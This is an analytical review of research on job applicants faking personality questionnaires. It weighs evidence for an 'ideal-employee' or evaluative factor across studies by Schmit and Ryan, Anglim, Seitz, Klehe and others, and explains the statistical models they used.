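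For many items, the ratings also depended on the job. *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* describes an experiment by Pauls and Crost in which people instructed to fake claimed to be more agreeable when applying for a nursing job than for a management job. Suppose that applicants for both jobs think the ideal conscientiousness score is 2, but that nursing applicants think the ideal agreeableness score is 2 and management applicants think it is 0. If half of each group shift their scores halfway toward these ideals, the two traits' scores correlate at 0.29 among the nursing applicants and 0 among the management applicants. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the correlation is about 0.15. Research that pools applicants for many jobs can therefore miss a common factor that is present in some of them, and the traits that make up the factor may differ between jobs.

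In *Spotting the "ideal" personality response*, Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues (2021) asked 436 people to find the ideal response to blocks of statements on a forced-choice test. People agreed only slightly when the statements in a block were closely matched for desirability, and agreed more when they were poorly matched. But even in the closely matched blocks, which statements looked better varied with the job.

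Applicants for the same position can also disagree about which traits are desirable. Kleinbub and Seitz (2026), in *When Perceptions of Social Desirability Differ*, cite Ziegler (2015), who had students fake an application for a psychology degree. Psychology students made themselves look less neurotic, whereas students of other subjects made themselves look more neurotic. When people fake in opposite directions, their changes partly cancel in the average and don't make the trait correlate consistently with the others. Outside job applications, Ludeke and colleagues (2013), in *Idiographically Desirable Responding*, studied 352 undergraduates and 541 middle-aged adults and found that people's views of which traits are desirable predicted which ones they overclaimed.

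### Where the ideal comes from

In both models people inflate several traits at once, but neither model explains why. Klehe and colleagues offer a psychological account based on schemas, organised sets of knowledge that people use to interpret a situation and decide what to do. One such schema is an applicant's picture of the ideal employee, which contains her beliefs about a well-qualified candidate for the job. The setting and the questions bring this schema to mind.

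According to Klehe and colleagues, she then compares each test item with this picture and gives a more favourable answer if it fits. She may simply exaggerate, or she may search her memory for occasions when she behaved that way, in which case the answer may feel true. The item "Am always prepared" fits most people's idea of a good employee, whereas "Have a soft heart" may not, so she would raise her answer to the first more than to the second, even if both were equally true of her. This would explain why some items load more heavily than others on the ideal-employee factor. Klehe and colleagues expected the highest loadings on conscientiousness and emotional stability, because employers value these traits most.

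The account also implies that people will fake more accurately when they know more about the role. Klehe and colleagues cite an experiment by Kroger and Turnbull (1975), in which participants could reproduce the personality profile of a familiar social role but did worse with an ambiguous one. Their profiles of the ambiguous role became considerably more accurate once they had more information about it.

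A shared picture of the ideal employee produces a factor only if applicants differ in how much it affects their answers. The difference could come from their honesty, their confidence or their skill at working out what the employer wants. If every applicant had the same picture and moved equally far towards it, b would be the same for all of them and unrelated traits would stay uncorrelated. Similarly, Anglim and colleagues point out that the main factor in a set of answers reflects social desirability only if the questionnaire has enough items on which one answer looks better than another, and if people differ enough in how they respond to those items.

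Applicants may also depart from the item-by-item procedure. Seitz and colleagues suggest that some look for the best answer to each item, while others know that testers add up the answers and so choose the highest option on every item for a desirable trait. If the second group thought agreeableness was wanted, they would raise their answers to "Have a soft heart" as much as to "Take time out for others". Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, argue that the same person may fake on some items and not on others, since applicants also want to seem credible and stay true to themselves. If such choices are haphazard, they add noise to the answers and weaken the common factor.

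Zickar and Robie (1999), in *Modeling faking good on personality items*, examined how faking affects single items. They asked military recruits to complete a personality inventory in one of three ways: honestly, faking good, or faking good after coaching. They then fitted a graded response model to the items from three of its scales. For each item, this model gives the probability that a person will choose a certain option or a higher one:

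P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − h)))

Here θ is the person's trait level, h is the trait level at which the probability reaches one half, and s is how steeply the probability rises around h. Each option above the lowest has its own h.

Faking could raise θ without changing h and s, so that fakers answer like honest people with more of the trait. Or it could change h and s for particular items. For example, fakers might agree with "Am always prepared" much more readily than honest people with the same estimated conscientiousness, but be no more likely to agree with "Like order". Zickar and Robie found a large difference in θ between the honest recruits and the fakers, but few differences in how the items worked. Their factor analyses also suggested that faking increased the variance that answers shared for reasons unrelated to the traits the scales were meant to measure, as the mechanism described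 above would.

The stability of the items helps explain why faking is hard to detect on a single scale, where inflated answers can look like those of someone who has more of the trait. Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues explain mathematically that their model cannot separate the trait from faking if a test measures only one trait and every answer looks better in direct proportion to how much of the trait it indicates. When a test measures several traits, unexpected correlations between them provide a clue to faking.

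But the result fits less easily with the idea that people compare each item with an ideal employee. If the recruits had done that, more items should have changed relative to others on the same scale. Perhaps the items within each scale looked about equally good, or most recruits decided which traits were wanted and raised all the relevant answers together. They were also faking under instructions, so any differences in inflation within a faking group came mainly from how much people exaggerated and how well they did it. Real applicants also differ in whether they fake at all, which could make the common variance larger or smaller than among the recruits.

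## Do applicants' answers contain an ideal-employee factor?

The evidence for an ideal-employee factor begins with Schmit and Ryan (1993), who compared students' and job applicants' answers to the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a short Big Five questionnaire, in *The Big-5 in Personnel-Selection*. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers choose the factors and the answers that load on each in advance, then check how closely the correlations predicted by this model match the real ones. A model with one factor per trait fitted the students' answers but not the applicants'.

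Schmit and Ryan suggested that the applicants' answers contained a sixth factor. *The Effects of Faking on the Construct Validity of Personality Questionnaires* (Tonković Grabovac, Jerneić and Galić, 2012) reports that a model that included this factor fitted significantly better. Klehe and colleagues summarise the items that loaded on it as describing someone hard-working, organised, likeable, courteous, considerate, active and self-reliant. These qualities come from at least three of the Big Five. Each item also still loaded on its own trait, so the sixth factor was additional to the usual five. Some items loaded on it more heavily than others. Klehe and colleagues take this as a sign that the factor is not just a side effect of asking every question in the same format, which should influence all the items about equally.

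The students and applicants probably also differed in age and work experience, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of applying for a job. Tonković Grabovac and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmatory factor analysis too restrictive for Big Five questionnaires, so a five-factor model can fail for reasons unrelated to faking. The applicants' result is notable mainly because the same model did fit the students.

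### Later reports of an extra factor

Klehe and colleagues list ten later reports of a sixth factor, or of high correlations between scales, in what they describe as applicant data. Half are conference papers. The list includes Pauls and Crost (2005), who wrote of a "faking factor", and Ellingson, Sackett and Hough (1999), but Tonković Grabovac and colleagues say that researchers in both studies told participants how to answer. The list therefore contains fewer than ten replications among real applicants.

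Cellar, Miller and colleagues (1996), in *Comparison of factor structures and criterion-related validity coefficients*, compared five-factor and six-factor models in an applied setting. They used two Big Five inventories, one built from pairs of opposite adjectives. They concluded that there was a sixth factor but that it was "still not clear" what it was (quoted in Klehe and colleagues).

The evidence from instructed faking is more consistent. Ziegler and Buehner (2009) used the NEO PI-R, a longer questionnaire that divides each of the Big Five into narrower traits called facets. They fitted a bifactor model to honest and instructed-faking answers. According to Anglim and colleagues, the model's general factor accounted for much of the faking and for the higher correlations that came with faking. A year later, Ziegler and other colleagues recommended that researchers repeat such work with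 real applicants.

Tonković Grabovac and colleagues examined how the structure changes as people fake more. They asked 412 students and recent graduates in Zagreb to complete a 300-item IPIP questionnaire twice, first honestly and then while imagining they were competing for either a generous grant or a free study trip. The researchers added up how far each person's five trait scores had moved, in either direction, and split the sample at the median into lighter and heavier fakers.

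In the honest answers, the thirty facets formed the expected five factors. In the imagined competition, the usual statistical rules for choosing the number of factors gave four for both the lighter and the heavier fakers, but the researchers kept five so that they could compare the results. Neuroticism still had a factor largely to itself among the lighter fakers. Among the heavier fakers, four of its six facets loaded most strongly, and negatively, on the same factor as competence and orderliness, which are facets of conscientiousness. Heavier fakers who claimed to be diligent also tended to claim to be calm, and the analysis could no longer separate the two traits cleanly.

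These participants faked far more than real applicants usually do. The lighter fakers raised their conscientiousness scores by 1.70 standard deviations and the heavier fakers by 4.25. In Birkeland and colleagues' meta-analysis, applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants. The experiment shows how very heavy faking affects a questionnaire, and milder faking may have a much smaller effect.

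Smith, Hanges and Dickson (2001), in *Personnel selection and the five-factor model*, point out that critics of the Big Five had predicted both that faking would add a factor and that it would remove one. If applicants answer with a particular job in mind, the structure should become more complex, as in Schmit and Ryan's sixth factor. If they simply choose what looks good, it should become simpler, because good answers on different traits go together. The two outcomes may be less different than they appear, since in both cases answers about different traits correlate more strongly. A common influence on several traits shows up as an extra factor when researchers add one to the model, and as a merging of traits when they don't.

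### Studies that found the usual structure

Smith and colleagues compared applicants, incumbents and students, and concluded that the five-factor model described all three groups adequately. This is the most direct challenge to Schmit and Ryan, because it also includes both real applicants and students. Tonković Grabovac and colleagues report that the study used the NEO PI-R, which would make it closely similar to Schmit and Ryan's. But Smith and colleagues name no questionnaire in their abstract, so that detail is a weak basis for explaining why the two studies disagree. An adequate fit also doesn't rule out a weak sixth factor, because it means only that the model meets a conventional standard, and a six-factor model might have fit better.

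Ellingson, Smith and Sackett (2001), in *Investigating the Influence of Social Desirability on Personality Factor Structure*, assembled four large data sets from different organisations, each with its own personality questionnaire. Within each set, they used a social desirability scale to form two groups, one of people who seemed to have answered honestly and one of people who seemed to have answered very favourably. In all four data sets, the relationships among the personality scales were much the same in both groups.

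The agreement across four questionnaires is impressive, but the way the groups were formed makes the result hard to interpret. Social desirability scales are a poor measure of faking because they also pick up real personality differences. If they failed to separate fakers from honest people here, the two groups contained similar amounts of faking, so we would expect similar correlations. If they succeeded, sorting people by how much they fake would have removed much of the effect the researchers were looking for. In the earlier example, where half the applicants moved halfway to an ideal, the two traits correlated at 0.29 in the whole sample but at 0 within each half.

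*Personality Test Validation Research* avoids this difficulty by comparing whole groups. This 2003 manuscript from Virginia Tech is a meta-analysis that estimates the correlations among seven traits (the Big Five, optimism and ambition) separately for applicants and incumbents. The correlations were almost the same in both groups. If hiring had made incumbents more alike, their correlations should have been lower than the applicants' even without any faking, so this result is stronger evidence against the factor than it first seems. However, Tonković Grabovac and colleagues note that incumbents may also exaggerate, for example in the hope of promotion. Two groups that exaggerate to a similar degree would show similar correlations.

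Smith and Ellingson (2002), in *Substance versus style*, attribute the conflict to instructed faking. They argue that most of the research showing that faking damages what personality tests measure relied on telling people to fake good, which exaggerates the damage. The studies described so far broadly support this explanation, except for Schmit and Ryan's, which used real applicants.

### A large rise in scores with little change in correlations

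Anglim and colleagues' study is well suited to settling the question because it combines real applicants, large matched groups and an analysis of individual items. The 1,613 applicants scored higher than the 1,613 non-applicants on honesty-humility (*d* = 0.86), extraversion (0.73), agreeableness (1.06) and conscientiousness (0.77). The groups hardly differed on emotionality (−0.14) or openness (0.09). The follow-up test showed that most of the gap on the first four traits came from the testing situation.

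Applicants and non-applicants differed on some facets even where their trait scores were nearly the same. Within emotionality, applicants described themselves as less anxious (−0.51) but slightly more sentimental (0.24). Within openness, they described themselves as more curious (0.21) and less unconventional (−0.22). A calm, warm, curious and not too unusual person is a plausible picture of an ideal employee.

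If the applicants had differed in how closely they matched their answers to this picture of the ideal employee, their traits should have correlated more strongly than non-applicants' traits did. Ignoring signs, the fifteen correlations among the six traits averaged 0.21 for non-applicants and 0.22 for applicants. In the earlier model, a correlation rose from 0 to 0.22 when about a third of applicants moved halfway to an ideal. A change of that size would have been easy to detect in samples this large.

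But the overall average hides some changes. Nine of the fifteen correlations involve emotionality or openness, traits on which applicants barely raised their scores. The table shows the other six, with the non-applicants' figure before the applicants' in each cell. The first column of figures uses ordinary trait scores. The other two use factors estimated from the items, which corrects for measurement error and generally makes correlations larger. The last row averages the published correlations.

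| Pair of traits | Trait scores | Factors, without an evaluative factor | Factors, with an evaluative factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility and extraversion | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.34 / 0.38 | −0.34 / −0.36 |
| Honesty-humility and agreeableness | 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.17 / 0.22 |
| Honesty-humility and conscientiousness | 0.28 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.57 | −0.05 / −0.02 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.32 |
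| Extraversion and conscientiousness | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.57 / 0.70 | 0.11 / 0.33 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.19 / 0.35 | 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.32 |
| Average | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.57 | 0.01 / 0.14 |

The correlations among the traits that applicants raised did increase a little. The average increase was only 0.03 between trait scores, but 0.10 between the factors in the model without an evaluative factor. Most of the increase involves extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The correlation between agreeableness and conscientiousness rose from 0.19 to 0.35, a difference about five times its standard error, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. But honesty-humility's correlations with extraversion and conscientiousness fell slightly in the trait scores, even though applicants had raised all three traits.

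Some applicants may present themselves as sociable, patient and diligent all at once, which would be a modest version of the ideal-employee factor. But Anglim and colleagues did not single out these three traits in advance, and the pattern stood out among fifteen correlations, so it needs confirmation in another sample. Overall, scores increased a lot while correlations changed little.

### The same factor in both groups

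Anglim and colleagues then added an evaluative factor on which all 200 items could load, which improved the model's fit for applicants and non-applicants combined. In a separate calculation, they extracted each group's first principal component, the weighted combination of items that captures the most variation in answers. The items' loadings on it correlated at 0.98 between the two groups. The items that went together most strongly were thus almost exactly the same among applicants as among people with nothing at stake.

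The evaluative factor was also clearly connected to social desirability. Items that loaded more heavily on it tended to differ more between applicants and non-applicants (a correlation of 0.90) and to shift more when MacCann's students were told to fake (0.86).

Mixing desirable and undesirable items partly inflates these figures. "Am always prepared" and "Leave my belongings around" have opposite signs on any measure of desirability, so two measures will correlate highly even if only their signs match. The sizes of the loadings on the evaluative factor averaged about 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If half the items were desirable and half undesirable, two sets of such loadings with matching signs but unrelated sizes would still correlate at 0.27² / (0.27² + 0.16²), or about 0.74. The published correlations are higher, so the sizes must also be related to some extent. Anglim and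 colleagues acknowledge that the correlations were substantially weaker when they ignored the signs.

Applicants scored 1.31 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on the evaluative factor. Once the model included this factor, the average gap on the four raised traits fell from 0.88 to 0.30, so a general shift towards desirable answers accounted for about two thirds of the difference. In contrast to Schmit and Ryan's account, this suggests that applicants scored higher on a dimension already present in the answers of people who had nothing to gain, rather than creating a new one.

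### Why higher scores need not mean higher correlations

The applicants also differed less from one another than the non-applicants did. The standard deviation of the evaluative factor among applicants was 0.74 times that among non-applicants. The ratio was 0.84 for the trait factors and 0.88 for the part of each answer that the model left unexplained.

The earlier example of a bifactor model shows what this does to correlations. "Am always prepared" and "Take time out for others" each had a loading of 0.5 on the common factor and 0.6 on their own trait. With every factor at a variance of 1, the two answers correlated at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now give the factors the spread that Anglim and colleagues found among applicants:

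- The variance of the common factor falls to 0.74² = 0.55, so the covariance of the two answers falls to 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.14.
- The variance of each answer falls as well, from 1 to 0.25 × 0.74² + 0.36 × 0.84² + 0.39 × 0.88² = 0.69.
- The correlation is 0.14 / 0.69, or about 0.20.

The evaluative factor contributes less to the correlations among applicants than among non-applicants, although applicants score much higher on it. But with that factor in the model, the trait factors correlate more strongly among applicants, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.13 for non-applicants, ignoring signs. These two differences roughly cancel out, which helps explain why the correlations between ordinary trait scores are almost the same in both groups.

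Anglim and colleagues think the spread narrowed mainly because people with less desirable honest answers have more room to raise them, and do. The agreeableness scores in their data fit this explanation. Non-applicants averaged 3.17 on the five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.45, and applicants averaged 3.60 with a standard deviation of 0.36. Both differences would appear if every applicant's score became 1.06 + 0.8*t*, where *t* is her honest score. Someone with an honest score of 2.27 would then gain 0.61 points, while someone with 4.07 would gain only 0.25. As in the earlier model, the correlations would not change if everyone followed such a rule on every trait.

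Real applicants don't all follow one rule, so this is only an illustration. The limits of the answer scale also explain between a fifth and a quarter of the narrower spread. Anglim and colleagues add that the smaller spread of the evaluative factor may be an artefact, because their model assumes that stronger agreement with an item is always better or always worse. If the best answer to an item is mild agreement, applicants will cluster there, and the clustering will show up in such a model as a lack of variation.

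### Using ratings of every possible answer

Seitz and colleagues dealt with this last problem by measuring desirability separately for every answer option. In their study, 3,046 applicants for apprenticeships at a German financial organisation completed a 48-item Big Five test with seven options per item. In a pilot study, 63 other people imagined being a school leaver applying to a bank and rated how desirable each option would look. The researchers averaged these ratings and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

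The ratings then entered the model as fixed weights. Leaving out response styles, the probability that someone chooses option *k* on an item is proportional to

e^(aθk + mfwₖ + gₖ)

Here θ is her level on the trait, *f* is her level of faking, and *a* and *m* are the item's slopes on θ and *f*. The options are numbered from 0 to 6, so a higher trait level always makes higher options more likely. The weight wₖ is the option's desirability, and gₖ is a constant reflecting the option's overall popularity.

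Suppose that on "I am talkative" the second-highest option has a desirability of 0.9 and the highest only 0.7 (invented values). The average slope for faking in the study was 1.69. Being one unit higher on faking would then multiply the odds of choosing the second-highest option over the highest by e^(1.69 × 0.2), or about 1.4. A higher level of the trait would shift the odds the other way. Differences like this help the model separate faking from the traits. Seitz and colleagues criticise the usual ideal-employee model for assuming that faking pushes answers in a straight line from one end of the scale to the other, and for not allowing faking to correlate with the traits.

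Adding faking to the model improved its fit beyond what response styles achieved and considerably lowered the correlations between the traits. The table gives the six pairs with the highest correlations in the simplest model and the average of all ten pairs, calculated from the published values.

| Pair of traits | Big Five only | With response styles | With response styles and faking |
|---|---|---|---|
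| Emotional stability and agreeableness | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Extraversion and openness | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

An average of 0.65 is very high for traits that are supposed to be distinct. Adding response styles to the model lowered the average by 0.19, and then adding faking lowered it by another 0.27, so faking accounts for only part of the reduction. A researcher who ignored response styles could easily have attributed the whole drop to an ideal-employee factor.

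Seitz and colleagues also did not estimate the correlations separately for people with little at stake. They judged the applicants' correlations too high by comparing them with earlier research. Such comparisons can mislead, because correlations between estimated factors are higher than correlations between scores. Among Anglim and colleagues' non-applicants, the average correlation between the same traits was 0.21 for scores and 0.37 for factors. Even so, the apprenticeship applicants' 0.65 is well above 0.37, which suggests that something was unusual about their answers or that the test's scales overlapped from the start.

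The researchers applied the model, as estimated from the applicants, to 365 incumbents who had taken the test for research, and compared them with the 546 applicants whom the organisation had hired. The hired applicants scored one standard deviation higher on the faking dimension (*d* = 1.00). The organisation may have favoured applicants who faked well, which would exaggerate the difference. The effect is probably small, because the hired group averaged 0.07 and the model sets the average for all applicants at 0. The gaps between the two groups on the Big Five became smaller when the model included faking.

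A flexible model might detect faking where there is none, so Seitz and colleagues tested theirs on simulated answers without faking. The standard statistical test wrongly selected the model with faking in only 2.4% to 5.3% of cases, close to the 5% expected by chance. The simulated traits were correlated, as the Big Five are in earlier research, so correlations between traits alone rarely led the test to select that model. Fitting it anyway produced small positive loadings and small correlations between faking and the traits, so they advise researchers to interpret such estimates only if the model with faking fits better.

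### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they test different claims. Schmit and Ryan tested whether five separate factors were enough to describe applicants' answers. The meta-analysis from Virginia Tech tested whether applicants' traits correlate more strongly than incumbents' do. Anglim and colleagues' results show that a common factor can improve the model even when the correlations are not much higher among applicants, because the factor is present in both groups.

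Instructed faking seems to change the structure of answers more clearly than real applications do. The amount of faking can't fully explain this difference. Anglim and colleagues' applicants outscored non-applicants by about as much as MacCann's students raised their scores when told to fake, at least on extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness, yet the applicants' correlations changed little. Instructions may have a larger effect because participants told to fake tend to raise their scores across the whole questionnaire and differ mainly in how much they raise them, which is the pattern a common factor requires. Real applicants may be more selective about which scores they raise.

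Anglim and colleagues' applicants were seeking many different jobs, and pooling them could have hidden factors specific to some jobs. Seitz and colleagues studied applicants for one kind of post at one organisation and found evidence of strong common influences. However, Anglim and colleagues reanalysed ratings, collected by Dunlop, Telford and Morrison, of how desirable each answer looked for four jobs. The answer option explained 45% of the variation, while differences between jobs in the effect of that option explained only 6%. If most of what looks good is the same for every job, pooling can hide only a small part of the effect.

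The comparison group may have mattered more. The non-applicants' average correlation of 0.21 was already high for the HEXACO. Anglim and colleagues cite a representative sample of the general population, from De Vries, Ashton and Lee (2009), in which it was 0.13. The applicants' 0.22 would have looked like a substantial increase over that figure. The non-applicants were contacts of a human resources consultancy, and some may have answered with their professional image in mind, even in confidential research. Language and culture could also explain the difference, since the representative sample was Dutch.

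The choice of questionnaire may also play a part. On Big Five tests, real applicants raise their scores most on conscientiousness and emotional stability, and the facets of these two traits merged among the heavier fakers in Zagreb. A correlation that depends on applicants claiming to be both calm and diligent would be hard to see on the HEXACO, whose emotionality scale mixes anxiety with sentimentality.

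A common factor is easier to detect by analysing items than scales, because items within one scale can differ in how desirable they look. Ellingson and colleagues and the Virginia Tech meta-analysis both analysed scales, which may have hidden such differences. But the choice between items and scales can't explain why applicants would differ from other people, because Anglim and colleagues analysed items and found nearly the same loadings in both groups.

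### What a better fit can prove

An additional factor usually improves a model's fit because it gives the model more ways to match the data. Statistical tests only partly account for this flexibility. Anglim and colleagues quote Murray and Johnson (2013), who warned in research on intelligence that a bifactor model may simply be better at accommodating "unmodelled complexity". For instance, if a few items on different scales have similar wording, a factor common to all the items can absorb some of the resulting correlations.

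The fall in the correlations between traits is not independent evidence either, because adding an evaluative factor to the model must move some of what the traits have in common into that factor. Anglim and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that the factor is still more than a statistical convenience, because its loadings follow social desirability and vary among items of the same trait, as their theory predicts. This makes it reasonable to call the factor evaluative, but it doesn't show that the favourable answers are false.

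The evaluative factor improved the fit of Anglim and colleagues' main models, but the fit was still below the usual standard. The factor raised the comparative fit index from 0.709 to 0.767. On this index, 0 means that a model does no better than assuming all the answers are unrelated, 1 is a perfect match, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Low values are common when a model contains 200 items, and another estimation method raised them by about 0.09, but much of the structure in the answers remained unexplained. Adding more factors might improve the fit again, but not all of them would merit a psychological interpretation.

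The strongest reason for caution is that the factor also appears when no job is at stake. Yang (2006) compared applicants with incumbents on the Global Personality Inventory, another Big Five test, and found a social desirability factor in both groups. Applicants scored higher on all five traits, but including this factor did not change how the items or scales loaded on those traits. A researcher who had studied only the applicants could have mistaken the factor for a product of the selection process.

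To connect a common factor with faking, researchers need to show at least that people score higher on it when they apply for a job than at other times. Anglim and colleagues and Seitz and colleagues both found this difference between groups, but neither measured the factor in the same people with and without a job at stake. Even if the same people scored higher when applying, that would leave part of the factor unexplained. Chen and colleagues (2016) called the factor "M", because the letter could stand for either method or meaning, and found initial evidence that people's scores on it agree to some degree with how others rate them. Some applicants may therefore be closer to the ideal employee than others, even without faking.

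## Is the factor deceit, self-image or skill at reading what is wanted?

The evaluative factor has almost the same loadings among applicants and non-applicants, but applicants score higher on it. Of two people with the same high score, one may have lied to get a job, while the other answered sincerely and thinks well of herself. Psychologists have offered several explanations of the factor, which lead to different predictions about who scores high and when.

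### Five explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is deliberate deceit. Another is a flattering self-image, which would make a person's answers favourable whether or not a job is at stake.

An applicant may also be describing how she behaves at work rather than in general. This explains applicants' higher average scores more easily than it explains a common factor. For a common factor to appear, people would have to differ in how much they change at work, and those who become much tidier there would also have to become much calmer and more considerate.

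Robert Hogan's socioanalytic theory treats questionnaire answers as self-presentation. It holds that people try to get along with others and to get ahead of them, and that both depend on reputation. People manage that reputation when they answer a questionnaire, much as they do when they talk with a new colleague. An applicant who can present herself well on paper should also be able to do so in a meeting. Klehe and colleagues quote a similar remark by the psychologist Kevin Murphy, that if faking means saying what you think you ought to say, "civilization" is already a word for it.

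Finally, people may really differ in general positivity. Some are more cheerful, confident and engaged than others, and this could affect behavior related to every trait.

| Explanation | Score when no job is at stake | Who scores high | Would people who know her agree with her answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deceit | Falls | People who want the job and are willing to lie | No |
| Flattering self-image | Changes little | People with high self-esteem | No |
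| Answering about work | Falls, unless the questions are about work | People who differ most between work and home | Colleagues would, family might not |
| Skilled self-presentation | Falls, though the skill remains | People who read situations well | Often, if she presents herself as well in person |
| General positivity | Changes little | Cheerful, confident people | Yes |

More than one explanation can be true of the same person. For example, an applicant who is skilled at reading what is wanted can use that skill to lie, and a confident applicant may exaggerate because she expects to live up to her answers.

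Klehe and colleagues report that the content of the factor sometimes depends on the job, which lasting positivity alone would not explain. In Pauls and Crost's experiment on instructed faking, emotional stability, conscientiousness and extraversion loaded on the extra factor when people imagined applying for a management job. When the job was in nursing, agreeableness loaded on it as well. Real applicants may not tailor their answers so thoroughly.

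### A two-day selection without a job

Klehe and colleagues tested whether the factor comes from skill at reading what is wanted. They put 149 recent or soon-to-be university graduates in Germany, with an average age of 27, through a two-day simulated selection. The participants came to practise applying for jobs and to get feedback. They first read an advertisement for a management trainee programme and wrote an application. The advertisement hinted at what the assessors would look for, such as willingness to accept responsibility and enjoyment of teamwork.

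During the two days, participants answered the 60 items of the NEO Five-Factor Inventory and took an intelligence test. They also gave a business presentation, scheduled a set of events, took part in two group discussions and answered 24 questions about work situations. For one question, they described how they would handle having to start a demanding new project after management had given their unfinished project to someone unfamiliar with it. Trained raters scored their planning, leadership and cooperation. Afterwards, 93% of participants called the situation realistic and 91% said they had put themselves in the position of an applicant.

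The researchers randomly combined the questionnaire items into groups of four, giving three groups per trait, and compared a five-factor model with one that added an ideal-employee factor. The extra factor raised the comparative fit index from 0.92 to 0.97. The average loadings on it were 0.67 for conscientiousness, 0.53 for emotional stability, 0.34 for agreeableness, 0.21 for extraversion and 0.17 for openness. Klehe and colleagues had predicted that conscientiousness and emotional stability would have the highest loadings.

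With all sixty items entered separately, the extra factor again improved the fit, but Klehe and colleagues call the fit of both models "miserable". Emotional stability items now had higher average loadings (0.46) than conscientiousness items (0.39). The two traits are therefore prominent under both methods, but their order depends on the method.

To find out whether the factor reflects inflated answers, the researchers compared the participants' scores with published norms from 11,724 people who had taken the test in anonymous studies. The participants scored significantly higher on 52 of the 60 items, with the largest gaps on conscientiousness (*d* = 1.10) and emotional stability (0.92). Items with larger gaps had higher loadings on the factor (a correlation of 0.89), and participants' factor scores correlated 0.70 with their estimated inflation. Klehe and colleagues conclude that the factor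 indicates distorted answers.

The 0.70 adds little support to that conclusion. Everyone who took the questionnaire had something at stake, so the researchers had to estimate each participant's inflation by comparing her answers with the norms. The norms are the same for everybody, and subtracting the same number from every person's average does not change a correlation. The 0.70 is therefore essentially the correlation between an unweighted average of each person's answers and a weighted sum of the same answers, and two such totals will be closely related whether or not anyone fakes. *Validity of evaluative factors from Big Five and HEXACO questionnaires* (Biderman, McAbee and colleagues, 2019) reports correlations between the two totals of 0.83, 0.66 and 0.84 on three questionnaires taken by American students who had no reason to impress anyone.

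The 0.89 is more informative, because an item's average answer is distinct from its correlations with other items. But it could arise without faking. Suppose a group stands δ higher than the public on a common factor, and item *j* has a loading of aⱼ. The group's average on that item is then aⱼδ higher, so the gap is largest on the items with the highest loadings. This is true whether the group is faking or really is more positive, diligent and calm. Klehe and colleagues see no reason for their participants' honest averages to differ from the norms, but people who give up two days to practise applying for jobs may well be more conscientious than the average person, and perhaps more so than the average graduate.

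### Knowing what the assessors want

The ability to identify criteria is skill at working out what an assessment is meant to measure. Klehe and colleagues tested it by having participants write down what they thought the assessors had been looking for, with up to six guesses after each large work exercise and up to two for each short question. At the end of the two days, participants received descriptions of the three qualities the raters had scored (planning, leadership and cooperation) and of three decoys. They then matched their earlier guesses to these descriptions and rated each fit from 1 (somewhat) to 4 (completely).

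A guess that matched a scored quality earned the rating given to that match, and a missed quality earned 0. In the paper's example, a participant guesses after one group discussion that the assessors were interested in teamwork and goal setting. She later matches teamwork to cooperation with a rating of 4 and goal setting to planning with a rating of 3, but she missed leadership. After the other discussion she guesses teamwork and influencing others, which earn 4 for cooperation and 4 for leadership, but she missed planning. Her score is (4 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 4) / 6 = 2.5. The participants' average was 1.76, so most of them were far from identifying everything that the raters scored. Klehe and colleagues cite earlier studies in which candidates typically identified a third to a half of the requirements, and those who identified more tended to do better in interviews and other assessments.

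The researchers then fitted a model in which this ability could influence both the ideal-employee factor and performance in the exercises. The ability predicted the factor with a coefficient of 0.54, so people one standard deviation higher on the ability were expected to score 0.54 standard deviations higher on the factor, other things being equal. Its coefficient for performance was 0.39.

When the researchers removed these two paths from the model, the factor predicted performance with a coefficient of 0.29, compared with only 0.03 when the paths were included. This difference would be expected if the same skill, seeing what the assessors want, led people both to give more favourable answers on the questionnaire and to do better in the exercises. That alone would link the factor to performance at about 0.54 × 0.39 = 0.21.

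However, a sample of 149 is too small to tell whether the factor has no separate link to performance or a moderate one. The published *p*-value for the 0.03 estimate is 0.86, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. That interval includes the original 0.29.

The direction of influence is also an assumption. Participants recorded their guesses about the same exercises that produced their performance scores, so someone who was alert and interested that day could have done well at both. They also rated how well their own guesses fitted. A person who judges her own work generously would get a higher score for the ability and would probably describe herself more favourably on the questionnaire too. This generosity could produce part of the 0.54.

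The factor's content also fits the explanation imperfectly. The raters scored planning, leadership and cooperation. An applicant who had worked this out should have raised her answers on conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. But extraversion had one of the lowest average loadings, and agreeableness loaded well below emotional stability, even though none of the three rated qualities clearly requires emotional stability. Klehe and colleagues themselves suggest that hard work and resilience fit a general stereotype of the ideal employee. Knowing this stereotype takes much less insight than working out what a particular set of assessors wants.

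Neither intelligence nor self-monitoring, the habit of watching and adjusting how one comes across, predicted the factor once the ability to identify criteria was in the model. The self-monitoring result seems to count against deceit, since people eager to impress should have scored higher, but the scale covered such things as interest in other people's opinions, and nobody measured the participants' willingness to lie. The participants also had no job to gain by lying. Klehe and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not establish how much of the factor was conscious.

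Klehe and colleagues also point out that people try unusually hard when assessors are watching, so ability matters more than it would on an ordinary working day. Reading the situation may also become less useful once an employee has learned what a routine job requires. The exercises were largely social, and the researchers think the link between the factor and performance might disappear in work such as programming. It might even become negative where an applicant has exaggerated a trait the job depends on, such as emotional stability in bomb disposal.

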